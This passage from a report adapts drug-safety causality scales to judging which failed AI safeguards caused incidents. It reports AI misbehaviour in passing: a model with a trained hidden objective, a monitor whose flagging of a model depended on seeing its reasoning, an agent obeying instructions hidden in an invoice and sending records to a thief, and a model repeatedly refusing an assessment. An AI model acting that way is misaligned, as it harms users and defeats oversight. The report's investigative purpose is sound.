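| 7. Known limits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 9. Earlier failure at this company | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Objective confirmation | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 2, possible | 3, possible | 6, probable | 9, definite | 3, possible |

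Every suspect scored the same 3 points for timing and confirmation. The scores differed most on alternative causes. An assessor could rule them out for the Claude intrusions because the harm followed directly from the model's actions and the transcripts recorded each step. In the Raine case, a person's own decision came between the chatbot's replies and the death, and that person had other reasons for despair.

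Each of the three "possible" ratings would take different evidence to resolve. xAI could raise the rating for Grok by publishing the results of tests it says it has already run. OpenAI could raise or lower the rating for GPT-4o's reward signal by running new training experiments, though these would be expensive. The rating for Adam Raine's death depends on how he would have responded to a different reply, and no company has a record of that.

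## Whether assessors agree and whether their ratings are right

A causality rating is reliable if different assessors reach the same result from the same evidence, and if each of them would reach it again some months later. It is valid if it is correct. Researchers can measure reliability by collecting several ratings of each case, but they have to know what caused the harm to measure validity.

Investigators can agree on a rating that is wrong. Ten investigators working from the logs alone would probably all rate the furniture retailer's profanity filter a "possible" cause of the leaked address, although nobody had installed it to catch addresses. But if one investigator rates a safeguard "doubtful" and another rates it "probable", at least one of them is mistaken.

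### Measuring agreement with kappa

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two investigators each decide whether a failed filter caused each of 100 incidents, and each answers "yes" half the time. If they decided by tossing coins, they would still agree on about 50 incidents. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

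kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the investigators agree on 70 incidents, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.4, meaning they achieved 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Gallagher and colleagues label kappa values by a common convention: "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "good" up to 0.80 and "very good" above that.

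Kappa falls when most cases land in one category, because chance agreement is then high. Suppose two investigators rate another 100 incidents, and each calls 95 of them "possible" and 5 "probable":

| | Second investigator: possible | Second investigator: probable |
|---|---|---|
| First investigator: possible | 91 | 4 |
| First investigator: probable | 4 | 1 |

The two assessors agree on 92 of the 100 incidents. Because each puts 95% of incidents in the same category, chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so kappa is only 0.16. If each had used the two categories equally often, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

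The low figure is informative here because the two investigators' ratings hardly help anyone find the stronger cases. At least one investigator chose "probable" for nine incidents, but both chose it for only one of them. However, kappas from studies with different mixes of cases are not strictly comparable. A scale for AI safeguards could easily have this problem, since nearly every incident with good logs gets the same 3 points for timing and confirmation. Anyone who tests such a scale should publish the number of cases in each category as well as the kappa.

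Researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close, so "possible" against "probable" counts as a smaller disagreement than "possible" against "definite". Weighted kappas are usually higher than unweighted ones.

### Agreement among drug assessors

Experts who work without a scale often disagree. Five senior experts independently estimated the probability that a drug was responsible in each of 150 cases, and researchers sorted the estimates into seven levels. The overall kappa was 0.20. It was between 0.30 and 0.40 for the levels "excluded", "likely" and "certain", but 0.13 or lower for the other four levels.

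Naranjo and colleagues designed their scale to reduce such disagreement. In their original test, two doctors and four pharmacists rated 63 suspected reactions using only the usual definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of cases, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.40. Six weeks later the same people rated the same cases with the scale, and agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, with kappas from 0.69 to 0.86. No comparison group rated the cases twice without the scale, so some of the improvement may have come from rating them a second time.

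Other teams have had less success with the scale. When Gallagher and colleagues' seven assessors applied it to two sets of 40 children's hospital cases, the kappas were 0.45 and 0.44. Their Liverpool tool did better on the same sets, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.60. On 37 case reports that they picked at random from a pharmacy journal, the Liverpool tool's kappa was 0.43.

Assessors differed by more than one category more often with the Liverpool tool than with the Naranjo tool. On the first set, 272 of the 280 Naranjo ratings were either "possible" or "probable", so two assessors were almost never that far apart. The Liverpool ratings were more spread out, and every pair of assessors differed by more than one category in at least 5% of cases.

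Mouton and colleagues then tested the Liverpool tool without its developers. Four assessors in Cape Town, all with long experience in drug safety, rated 48 cases, each a drug-event pair from South African hospital admissions. For each case, the researchers randomly chose two assessors to use the Liverpool tool and had the other two use the WHO-UMC categories, so that nobody rated the same case twice. The assessors agreed on 22 of the 48 cases with the Liverpool tool (kappa 0.27) and on 34 with WHO-UMC (kappa 0.61).

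The mix of categories does not explain this gap, because chance agreement, calculated from the total number of ratings in each category, was similar for the Liverpool tool (about 28%) and WHO-UMC (about 26%). But the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 48 cases. The average kappa across pairs of assessors differed by 0.35 (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.65).

| Study | Method | Assessors and cases | Kappa |
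|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | Naranjo, tested by its developers | 6 assessors, 63 cases | 0.69 to 0.86, by pair |
| Gallagher and colleagues | Naranjo, tested by others | 7 assessors, two sets of 40 | 0.45 and 0.44 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | Liverpool, tested by its developers | 7 assessors, sets of 40, 40 and 37 | 0.48, 0.60 and 0.43 |
| Mouton and colleagues | Liverpool, tested by others | 4 assessors, 48 cases | 0.27 |
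| Mouton and colleagues | WHO-UMC, tested by others | 4 assessors, 48 cases | 0.61 |

Both scales thus did best when their designers used them. One likely reason is that designers share an understanding of the questions that the printed form doesn't convey. The Liverpool team had discussed 80 cases while revising its flowchart, whereas the assessors in Cape Town had practised on ten. The Cape Town assessors were also used to judging cases as a whole, as WHO-UMC requires, and they came from one department, so they may have shared habits that helped them with WHO-UMC. A new scale for safeguards is therefore likely to be less reliable outside the company or institute that writes it.

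Some of the disagreement comes from the assessors' temperaments. In Cape Town, one assessor tended towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely", whichever method they used.

Reducing the number of rating categories improves agreement less than one might expect. *Trust but Verify*, by Ball, Talal and colleagues, describes a test at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in which three adjudicators rated reports on a five-point scale. Even after researchers merged the five points into two groups, all three adjudicators agreed on only 61% of the reports. Three people choosing at random between two equally likely groups would all agree 25% of the time.

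In a 2008 systematic review, Taofikat Agbabiaka and colleagues counted 34 methods for assessing adverse drug reactions, none of which was generally accepted.

### Scores and expert panels for liver injury

A more specific scale might produce better agreement. *RUCAM-ascertained immunology and autoimmunity specifics of six idiosyncratic drug-induced liver injury types*, which favours the RUCAM scale for liver injury, argues that different investigators should get nearly the same score because the criteria are objective.

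Measured results are less encouraging. Rochon, Protiva and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of the Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method for Assessing Causality*, had three reviewers independently score 40 patients, then score them again at least five months later. Reliability was 0.45 between reviewers and 0.54 between a reviewer's own two scores, on a measure that, like kappa, has a maximum of 1. Reviewers gave the same score both times in only 26% of cases. In 12%, the two scores differed by more than three points, which is enough to move a patient into a different band.

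The test should have been easy, because each patient had taken one of four drugs well known to injure the liver. But every patient's doctor already blamed the drug, and reliability coefficients, like kappas, tend to be lower when the cases are similar. How the cases were selected does not explain why reviewers so often disagreed with their own earlier ratings.

The doctors who enrolled the patients also gave higher scores than the two outside reviewers, averaging 7.2 points against 6.4. These doctors had decided that the drug was responsible before filling in the form. An engineer investigating an incident at their own company may similarly have a theory before scoring it.

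The American research network behind this study also developed an alternative, in which liver specialists follow a structured procedure to assign each case one of five levels of likelihood. *Causality assessment in drug-induced liver injury using a structured expert opinion process* (Rockey and Seeff, 2010) found that assessors agreed more with this process than with RUCAM, but that their opinions still varied considerably with both. Assessors also tended to rate the drug as a less likely cause when they used RUCAM. This is another comparison in which a method's developers found that their own method performed better.

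*Reliability of causality assessment for drug, herbal and dietary supplement hepatotoxicity* compared the results when cases went through the panel process twice. The two results were within one category of each other in 93% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.60. But in 14% of cases they fell on opposite sides of the 50% line, so a court deciding whether the drug was more likely than not the cause could have reached a different answer depending on which result it saw.

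The same ratings can appear to agree more or less depending on the statistic used. In *The determination of causality of drug induced liver injury in patients*, four assessors applied an updated version of RUCAM to patients with COVID-19. The average kappa between pairs of assessors was 0.45, which counts as "moderate". The paper also reports an intraclass correlation, which counts near misses as partial agreement, and describes the result of 0.79 as "excellent reliability".

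### Alternative causes and avoidability

Assessors disagree most about alternative causes. In Cape Town, the two clinicians judged the patient's underlying disease an unlikely cause 17 times out of 27, and the two pharmacists only 7 times out of 28. With RUCAM, causes other than drugs were one of the two categories on which reviewers were least consistent. Scores in that category range from −3 to +2, and some reviewers went from one end to the other when they scored the same patient a second time.

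Investigators of AI incidents would probably have the same difficulty. An investigator who mistakes a second failed safeguard in series for an alternative cause lowers the Naranjo total by 3 points, because the question about alternative causes then scores −1 instead of +2. A scale for safeguards would therefore need a written rule for this question, with worked examples, more than finer distinctions elsewhere.

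Judging whether a safeguard was inadequate may be even harder. The closest question in drug safety is whether a reaction was avoidable, which depends on what good practice required as well as on what happened. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether the reactions in 50 reports were avoidable. Their kappa was 0.31, and kappas for individual pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.12 to 0.75.

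### Language models as assessors

Language models can rate reports far faster than people, and researchers have begun to test how well the models do. In *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Ohta found no completed or planned review of this research when preparing one in 2026.

*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of two models that are now long out of date, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models used a World Health Organization questionnaire for vaccines to assess 150 American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. GPT-3.5's median agreement with a human expert, question by question, was 71%, and Gemini's was 53%. Two human experts agreed with each other on 94%. GPT-3.5 followed the procedure correctly in 34% of cases and Gemini in 7%. In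 one case, Gemini refused 14 times to do the assessment.

Newer models agree more closely with experts. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models with the majority opinion of three experts on 337 drug-event pairs. Agreement with the majority opinion, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 depending on the model and the wording of the instructions, compared with 0.76 among the experts.

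One of the best configurations did well on pairs the experts called "certain", "probable" or "unlikely", but poorly on "possible". Its F1 score, which combines how many of the experts' "possible" cases it found with how often its own "possible" ratings matched theirs, was 0.29 for that category and at least 0.79 for the other three. Human experts also disagree most about middling cases. The study used only reports with complete treatment dates for every drug, so its cases were easier than the average report regulators receive.

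The models' ratings agreed more closely across repeated runs than with the experts' ratings. Over five runs on the same cases, kappas ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. A model can repeat the same mistake in every run, so its ratings still need to be checked for accuracy.

*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system that divides causality assessment among four AI agents. One searches the medical literature, one checks the drug's label, one looks for objective evidence, and one weighs the clinical details. In a test on 215 reports containing 1,562 drug-event pairs, MARCA's final Naranjo category matched the human reference for 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.59.

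That result needs several qualifications. A junior human assessor converted the agents' written explanations into points. A junior assessor had also drafted the reference ratings, and if this was the same person, the two sets of scores were not independent. One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. Since the reference contained only ten "probable" ratings and no "definite" ones, the test shows little about how MARCA handles strong evidence.

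MARCA's results for individual questions show why kappa matters. On timing, MARCA and the reference agreed on 96.8% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.49 because nearly every pair scored 0 for lack of dates. On five other questions, every pair scored 0 in both sets of ratings, so agreement was 100% and kappa could not be calculated. Agreement was weakest on alternative causes, with a kappa of 0.27. MARCA scored that question lower than the reference 205 times and higher 23 times.

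A developer can also raise agreement by tuning a model to the reference answers. Heckmann and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's final category matched the experts' in 45% of reports, and in 72% after they adjusted the model's temperature setting using a measure of how closely its answers and reasoning resembled the experts'. An investigator with a new incident has no expert answers to tune against, so 45% is the better guide to how that model would have performed in practice.

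Models do better when they only have to pick the main suspect. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models named a drug that experts also considered a primary suspect in 87% to 92% of cases, compared with 87% for pharmacy students and 78% for the people who had filed the reports. This task was easier partly because the experts had accepted more than one drug in 28 of the 45 cases, and naming any of them counted as correct. Picking one main suspect is also less useful for AI incidents, because several safeguards are often joint causes.

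### Labels on AI incidents

No one appears to have published figures on how well assessors agree when judging whether a particular safeguard's failure caused an AI incident. The existing agreement figures are for simpler labels.

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to rate the severity of harm in the AI Incident Database. Spot checks suggested that the model's rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents, and much further off for a few. The 20% figure is rough and isn't corrected for chance agreement. Mylius traced some of the larger gaps to sparse or inconsistent reports. Severity should be easier to label than cause, because a report usually describes the harm but may not mention the safeguards.

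Agreement can be much higher when assessors have full logs and tested definitions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted failures of multi-agent AI systems into 14 types, such as ignoring another agent's message or stopping too early. Their annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 after refining the definitions together. As with the drug scales, people who did not help develop the definitions might agree less. Assigning a type also requires identifying only what went wrong in a run, which is often visible in the log, and not what would have happened otherwise.

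### When the consensus is wrong

All the above studies of language models treat human opinion as the correct answer. This is reasonable while models are clearly worse than experts, but it becomes misleading as the models improve.

If three experts independently judge whether a drug caused each patient's illness, and each is right 70% of the time, their majority opinion is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A model that always gave the true answer would agree with the majority in only 78% of cases, so it would appear to be a worse assessor than a model that always gave the majority's answer, including its mistakes. If the experts learned from the same misleading textbook, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their majority may be right little more often than one expert.

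Improving agreement doesn't ensure that the ratings are right. The experts in the WHO-UMC study missed their own targets for agreement in a first trial. They then discussed their differences, agreed on how to interpret the criteria, and reached kappas of 0.64 on a second set of cases and 0.76 in the main study. The discussion made their ratings more consistent and may have made them more accurate, but a group can also agree on a wrong interpretation.

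Human consensus is still useful for some purposes. A regulator that wants every office to apply the same rules can measure agreement between a model's ratings and those of the regulator's staff to check whether the model applies the rules as they would. This agreement should not be presented as evidence that the ratings are correct.

### Validity without a record of the true cause

Drug safety has no independent record of what caused each patient's illness. *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* states that no true gold standard exists and that neither of the two most popular methods has been validated.

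Naranjo and colleagues did report that their scale was valid, but in senses that don't guarantee correct ratings. Content validity means that a scale covers the relevant evidence, consensual validity means that experts approve of it, and concurrent validity means that its results match those of another accepted method. A scale could pass all three tests and still point to the wrong drug if the experts and the other method shared its errors.

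The developers of RUCAM came closer to an independent standard. According to *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury*, they tested it on cases in which the injury had returned when the patient took the drug again (a positive rechallenge). But a positive rechallenge itself earns up to 3 points on RUCAM, so the test is fair only if the assessor scores the first episode alone. Patients who take a suspected drug again are also rare and atypical, and only one of the 40 patients in Rochon and colleagues' study had done so.

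Population data allow a partial check on methods that produce probabilities. If a drug causes at least two of every three liver injuries among its users, an assessor's estimates of the probability that the drug caused each injury should average about 67% or more. An average of 30% would prove that the estimates were too low overall, but not which patients' estimates were wrong. The Naranjo bands can't be checked this way because nobody has said what percentage "probable" stands for.

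Without a standard to check ratings against, we can't easily tell whether a scale, a panel or a model is best. LiverTox notes that it is unclear whether expert opinion is more accurate than the published scoring systems. Ball and colleagues add that nobody has fully written down how FDA reviewers get from a report to a conclusion, which leaves no basis for verifying an algorithm meant to do the same job.

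### Tests with planted faults

AI researchers can create incidents whose causes they know. It would be unethical to poison patients to test whether doctors can identify the poison, but a researcher can sabotage a filter in an isolated copy of a system without hurting anyone.

For example, a researcher could use a copy of the furniture retailer's system to produce 100 incidents in which the address filter fails and a customer learns another customer's address. In 50 of them, the filter's failure causes the leak. In the other 50, the filter misses an address in one of the agent's draft replies, but the customer never receives that reply and learns the address from a misdirected delivery notice. Investigators get the logs without being told which incidents are which, and rate the filter with the scale under test.

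Suppose assessors rate the filter "probable" or higher in 40 of the 50 incidents it caused and in 10 of the 50 it did not cause. They have then given that rating 50 times and been right 40 times, or 80%. The researcher could do the same count separately for "possible", "probable" and "definite" to give each a measured percentage, which no drug scale has.

Those percentages depend on how many of the incidents really had the suspected cause. If failed filters cause only 100 of every 1,000 incidents that investigators see in practice, investigators with the same error rates would rate the filter "probable" or higher in 80 of those 100 incidents and in 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of those 260 ratings, or 31%, would be right.

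The researcher also has to check that the planted fault caused the damage. In the replay of the retailer's leak, about one leak in eleven would probably have happened even with the repaired filter. To find these, the researcher can repeat each run that leaked with a working filter and the same random choices, and count the fault as the cause only if the leak disappears.

Anthropic has run an exercise of this type on the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, pleasing the systems that score its answers, and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model as an ordinary customer can, failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a success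 rate, but the result suggests that whether investigators reach the right answer depends heavily on their access. A test of a causality scale should therefore give them the same records they would have in a real case.

Planted faults have limits as a standard. Researchers can only plant faults they have thought of, and a filter that is switched off is easier to spot than one that has become slightly worse at recognising danger in long conversations. Investigators who know they are being tested also expect to find a fault. The method covers only what happens inside the system, so it could not check an investigator's judgement of how Adam Raine would have responded to a safer reply.

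### Benchmarks for locating errors

Computer scientists have built tests of a related skill, finding the mistake that ruined a task by reading the task's log. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known one, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. This definition is a form of the but-for test and assumes that each failure has one decisive error.

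The best method in the original paper identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. In a second benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), models must locate and classify every error in 148 long records of agents at work. The best model in its first tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Later methods improved on these results. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) instructs a model to infer why a step went wrong, imagine a correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It found the right step in 47% of failures from the automatically generated systems in Who&When and 29% of failures from the more complicated hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) inserted errors into successful runs and replayed failed runs with single steps corrected, which produced thousands of examples with known causes. A small model trained on these examples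 outperformed much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18% on Who&When.

All these scores come from models available in 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to what the best current ones can do. Naming the responsible agent was much easier than finding the step, and that order of difficulty may persist in newer models. Similarly, naming a suspected drug is easier than rating how likely it is to be the cause.

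The answers in *Who&When* are also human judgements about which correction would have made the task succeed, so a high score on the benchmark means agreement with the annotators. The examples behind *AgenTracer* have a firmer basis, because its developers either inserted the error or reran the task to see whether the correction worked. For safeguards, this kind of evidence would be more useful, even if it covered fewer incidents.

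A good score on these benchmarks would not prove that a model can assess safeguards. An agent's mistake, such as a wrong calculation or a search for the wrong file, appears in the log, but a failed safeguard may leave no trace there. To suspect the retailer's filter, an assessor has to notice that it should have blocked the reply and didn't, which requires a list of the safeguards as well as the log. The benchmark tasks also have clearly right or wrong answers, whereas people may disagree about whether a reply was dangerous.

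The technique transfers to AI incidents better than the scores do. A developer could take attacks that its safeguards normally stop, disable one safeguard at a time, keep the runs in which harm occurs, and ask people and models to identify the missing safeguard. To test whether assessors can recognise joint causes and irrelevant failures, some runs should have two safeguards disabled and others should include a safeguard that failed without affecting the outcome. A scale borrowed from drug safety is most likely to mislead assessors in these two situations.

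## Objections to naming a single cause

A scale could do well in tests with planted faults and still be the wrong tool. Safety researchers have argued for decades that accidents in complicated systems have no single cause, and that investigators who look for one often repair the wrong thing. Most of them were writing about hospitals, aircraft and chemical plants. Applied to causality scales, their argument runs as follows:

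1. Incidents arise from several conditions acting together.
2. An assessor with a causality scale scores one suspect at a time.
3. Scoring suspects one at a time hides how they acted together.
4. The scores therefore direct repairs to the wrong place.

### Accidents with several causes

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares a system's layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident can happen when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips, mistakes and broken rules by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, builders and managers introduced, sometimes years earlier. At the furniture retailer whose agent gave a man another customer's address, the out-of-date address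 list was a latent condition that an inspector could have found before the leak.

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook argues that a catastrophe requires several small failures, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Cook therefore calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, and thinks people do so because they need something specific to blame.

Cook's premise is true of most AI incidents, at least where developers have put several safeguards in series. Whether his conclusion follows depends on what "cause" means. These accidents have no cause if a cause must be sufficient by itself, but under the but-for test every necessary failure is a cause. A "definite" rating for the retailer's filter means only that its failure was one of the causes, and the model's training could deserve the same rating. Cook's objection is valid against readers who mistake the highest-rated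 suspect for the whole explanation.

In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) discuss eight problems with the method in healthcare. The first is its name, which implies that an investigator can find one cause or a few. They also think the method too often produces a simple linear story. But *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care that uses the method, states that root cause analysis assumes multiple causes. Official forms for AI incidents also differ. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters give "the likely cause" on the European Commission's template, while on the OECD's they can distinguish a direct cause from a contributing factor.

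### Accidents in which the safeguards worked

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that investigators should look for more than failures. She describes a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Workers were warming up a reactor after maintenance when an unforeseen chemical reaction began to produce gas. Liquid rose too high in a connected vessel, and an automatic system closed the outlet to keep the liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. The reactor exploded even though the protection devices had all worked as designed.

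The adapted Naranjo questions are about a safeguard that failed, so they are poorly suited to cases where a safeguard worked as intended and still contributed to harm. Suppose the hardware shop's filter blocks every reply that mentions poisonous gas. A customer asks whether to add a second drain cleaner, and the chatbot writes a warning that the mixture would release such a gas. The filter blocks the warning, and the customer sees only an error message, tries the mixture and is injured. The filter contributed to the injury even though it missed nothing it was meant to block. An investigator could still treat the blocking rule as a suspect and replay the conversation without it, but would first have to think of suspecting a safeguard that worked.

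Leveson's alternative, an accident model called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the limits the system must stay within, such as a maximum pressure, and the controllers that should enforce them, including software, operators, managers and regulators. Each controller acts on a model of the current situation, and feedback should keep that model accurate. An accident can happen because a controller's model is wrong.

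The retailer's leak fits this description well. The limit was that no customer should receive another customer's address. The filter was a controller, and its model of the situation was its address list, which was wrong because nobody had updated it for a month. An analyst using STAMP would ask why the updates stopped, who was responsible for them and why nobody noticed. Leveson asked the same kind of question about Moerdijk, all the way up to the government inspectors, who had mostly checked that the company had the right written procedures.

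Besides answering these questions about why the filter was faulty, an investigator needs to determine whether the fault mattered in this incident, which is the purpose of a causality scale. STAMP is not meant to grade the likelihood that a particular fault made the difference, and there is little evidence on whether it prevents more accidents than older approaches. Leveson notes that researchers have made very few scientific comparisons of STAMP-based hazard analysis with HAZOP, the method that chemical companies commonly use.

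### How the method shapes the findings

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals. They concluded that each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and that the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions. Those causes then typically become the list of things to fix. An investigator who uses a scale for safeguards will therefore find failed safeguards, and is less likely to conclude that the shop should never have let a chatbot give advice about chemicals.

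An investigator can have several explanations of the same event to choose from. Before a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, the pilot of an American Airlines jet asked for permission to fly the approach named after a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, Romeo, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), lists seven explanations for the link between the pilot's request and the wrong entry. One is that the pilot failed to check the new course. Others are that the chart and the computer used different codes for Rozo, that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate codes, and that the industry lacked a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the link, so which one an investigator picks may depend more on the investigator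 than on the crash.

An investigator could rate each of the seven explanations separately, and several might deserve a high rating. This would keep the investigator from choosing one too early, but it wouldn't reveal an explanation that nobody had proposed.

### AI frameworks that look for several causes

Some frameworks for AI incidents are meant to produce a longer list of suspects. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides causes into three kinds:

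- System factors are features that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with malicious text.
- Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan use the term for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

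Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. When the accountancy firm's agent sent tax records to a thief, the thief's invoice contained hidden instructions (a contextual factor), the code around the model had not removed them (a system factor), and the agent treated them as instructions from the firm (a cognitive error). Different people can act on each factor. The developer can improve how the software cleans incoming documents, and the firm can block unknown senders. The framework generates hypotheses and identifies the records needed to test them, but it does not grade how likely each hypothesis is, which a causality scale could do.

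An earlier system included a simple grade of certainty. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) had experts infer technical causes from public reports in the AI Incident Database. The experts marked each label "known" if they were nearly certain it applied and "potential" if they were less sure. The first 41 incidents had an average of 3.78 technical causes. About 51% of all labels, which also covered the systems' goals and methods, were "potential".

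That average only weakly supports the premise that incidents have several causes. Two labels may describe the same failure, and the experts had no way to test whether the harm would have occurred without a given cause. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the database's classification systems covers all of its incidents.

The newest of these frameworks, from *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026), adapts the meetings in which surgeons review deaths and complications without assigning blame. Reviewers record what exposed the weakness, how the AI system or its use created a risk, how this affected care, and what the hospital should change. In one illustrative case, a new patient's bottle of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, was labelled to be taken daily instead of weekly, and her medical records didn't give the frequency. The AI model used the label's instruction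 and recommended a refill, which could have poisoned her. The proposed fixes include an automatic check of the frequency and a review by a pharmacist.

Mui and colleagues object to blaming either the AI system or the doctor alone. Their reviewers trace where the risk entered and how it spread, from the patient's records through the model's output to the doctor's action. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five cases. This is weak evidence of reliability because the cases were illustrations and the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's four authors. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing with other reviewers and in other hospitals.

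### Scoring several suspects

Assessors do score one suspected cause at a time, but they can repeat the scoring for each one, as they do when a patient takes several drugs. Separate scores still don't capture how the suspected causes interacted.

The pharmacists John Horn and Philip Hansten and their colleague Lingtak-Neander Chan published the Drug Interaction Probability Scale in 2007 to address this problem. Suppose a woman has taken warfarin, which prevents blood clots, for years without trouble. Her doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, and she starts to bleed. In the scale's terms, warfarin is the "object drug", whose effect changes, and the antibiotic is the "precipitant drug", which causes the change.

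The assessor answers ten questions about the pair of drugs and adds up the points. A total above 8 makes the interaction a "highly probable" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 2 to 4 "possible" and less than 2 "doubtful". For the dechallenge, the doctor stops the antibiotic and leaves the warfarin unchanged. The assessor adds 1 point if the problem then subsides and subtracts 2 if it doesn't. If the problem returns when the patient takes the antibiotic again, the assessor adds 2 more points.

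The same procedure can reveal an interaction in an AI system. In one of the Claude intrusions, an unchanged monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions after Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcripts. The reasoning corresponds to the antibiotic and the monitor to the warfarin. An investigator who scored the model and the monitor separately could have missed the interaction.

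The drug interaction scale would give the wrong result for the accountancy firm, where the agent sent the records both by email and by upload. Repairing the email limit alone would not have stopped the theft, so the assessor would subtract 2 points, even though the failures of the email and upload limits together allowed it. A scale for safeguards would therefore need a question about whether repairing several safeguards at once would have prevented the incident.

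### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Another way to describe joint causes is to give each a share. Applied Clinical Trials' *Reasoning About Individual Drug Causality in a Multifactorial World* (2026) discusses an older patient with muscle problems who takes a statin to lower cholesterol and another drug that slows the statin's breakdown. The patient also has an untreated thyroid disease. Rating the statin a "possible" or "probable" cause doesn't show how much it contributed. The commentary proposes estimating the extra risk from each factor and dividing the total among them. It gives the interaction between the two drugs the largest share, followed by the statin and then the thyroid disease, but gives no figures.

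Dividing the total requires a rule, and different rules give very different shares. Suppose the shop's employee approves every reply, so that its three safeguards are in series. An investigator collects 1,000 dangerous requests that got past all three, then tests them again with different repairs:

| Repair | Requests that still get past | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Better refusal training | 100 | 90% |
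| Better filter | 200 | 80% |
| Better human review | 300 | 70% |
| All three | 6 | 99.4% |

The last row assumes that the repaired safeguards miss requests independently (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006). The shares for the three single repairs add up to 240% because, as in Rothman's model, most of these requests would have been stopped by more than one of the repairs on its own.

An investigator who wants shares that total no more than 100% could add the repairs one at a time and credit each with the further requests it stops. But the shares depend on the order. Better human review gets 70% if it comes first but only 1.4% if it comes last, when the other two repairs have left just 20 requests. Averaging each repair's share over all six possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value, gives about 39% for the training, 33% for the filter and 27% for the review. These averages could help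 three companies divide the cost of compensation. They are a poor guide to choosing repairs, because a manager who saw 27% would not guess that better review alone would have stopped 70% of the requests.

A company that can afford only one repair should compare the figures in the table with what each repair costs. It should recalculate the figures before choosing the next one. Once better training has reduced the 1,000 requests to 100, the better filter would stop 80 more, or 8% of the original number, instead of the 80% it would have stopped without the better training.

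### One weakness behind several failures

Calculations of this kind can be badly wrong if the safeguards share a weakness. When that weakness makes several of them fail together, engineers call it a common-cause or common-mode failure. According to *Swiss cheese model*, an explanation from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the holes in healthcare safeguards often line up, more than they would if their locations were independent.

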